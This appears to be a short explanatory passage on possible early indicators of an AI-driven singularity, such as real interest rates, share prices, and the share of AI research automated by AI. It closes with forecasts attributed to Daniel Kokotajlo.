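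Economists have proposed a possible early sign of explosive growth. If such growth were coming, it should show up in real interest rates, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Rates would rise because people who expect to be several times richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and firms that expect very high returns want to borrow more.

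This indicator measures what investors believe, so rates could rise even if no singularity is coming, or stay low when one is. Share prices are even harder to interpret. In the week of Wang's essay, the Nasdaq, an American stock index full of technology companies, lost everything it had gained in 2026. The fall could reflect disbelief in superintelligence, but higher interest rates also tend to lower share prices.

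Sarma and colleagues suggest more direct indicators, saying governments should reconsider their longer timelines if AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, or if AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research. Either event could be dated. Anthropic's figure of 26% for the work that Claude led in August may measure something close to the second, though only at one company and by its own count. Half is a sensible threshold for a warning, but it is a round number, like Kurzweil's billionfold increase.

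In November, the blogger thezvi reported in *AI #194* that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, now expected an intelligence explosion in 2027. The post advised readers to prepare for a disrupted 2027, but also for the possibility that life would still look mostly normal in 2029. If Kokotajlo is right and 2029 still looks mostly normal, most people will not have noticed the start of a singularity two years earlier.
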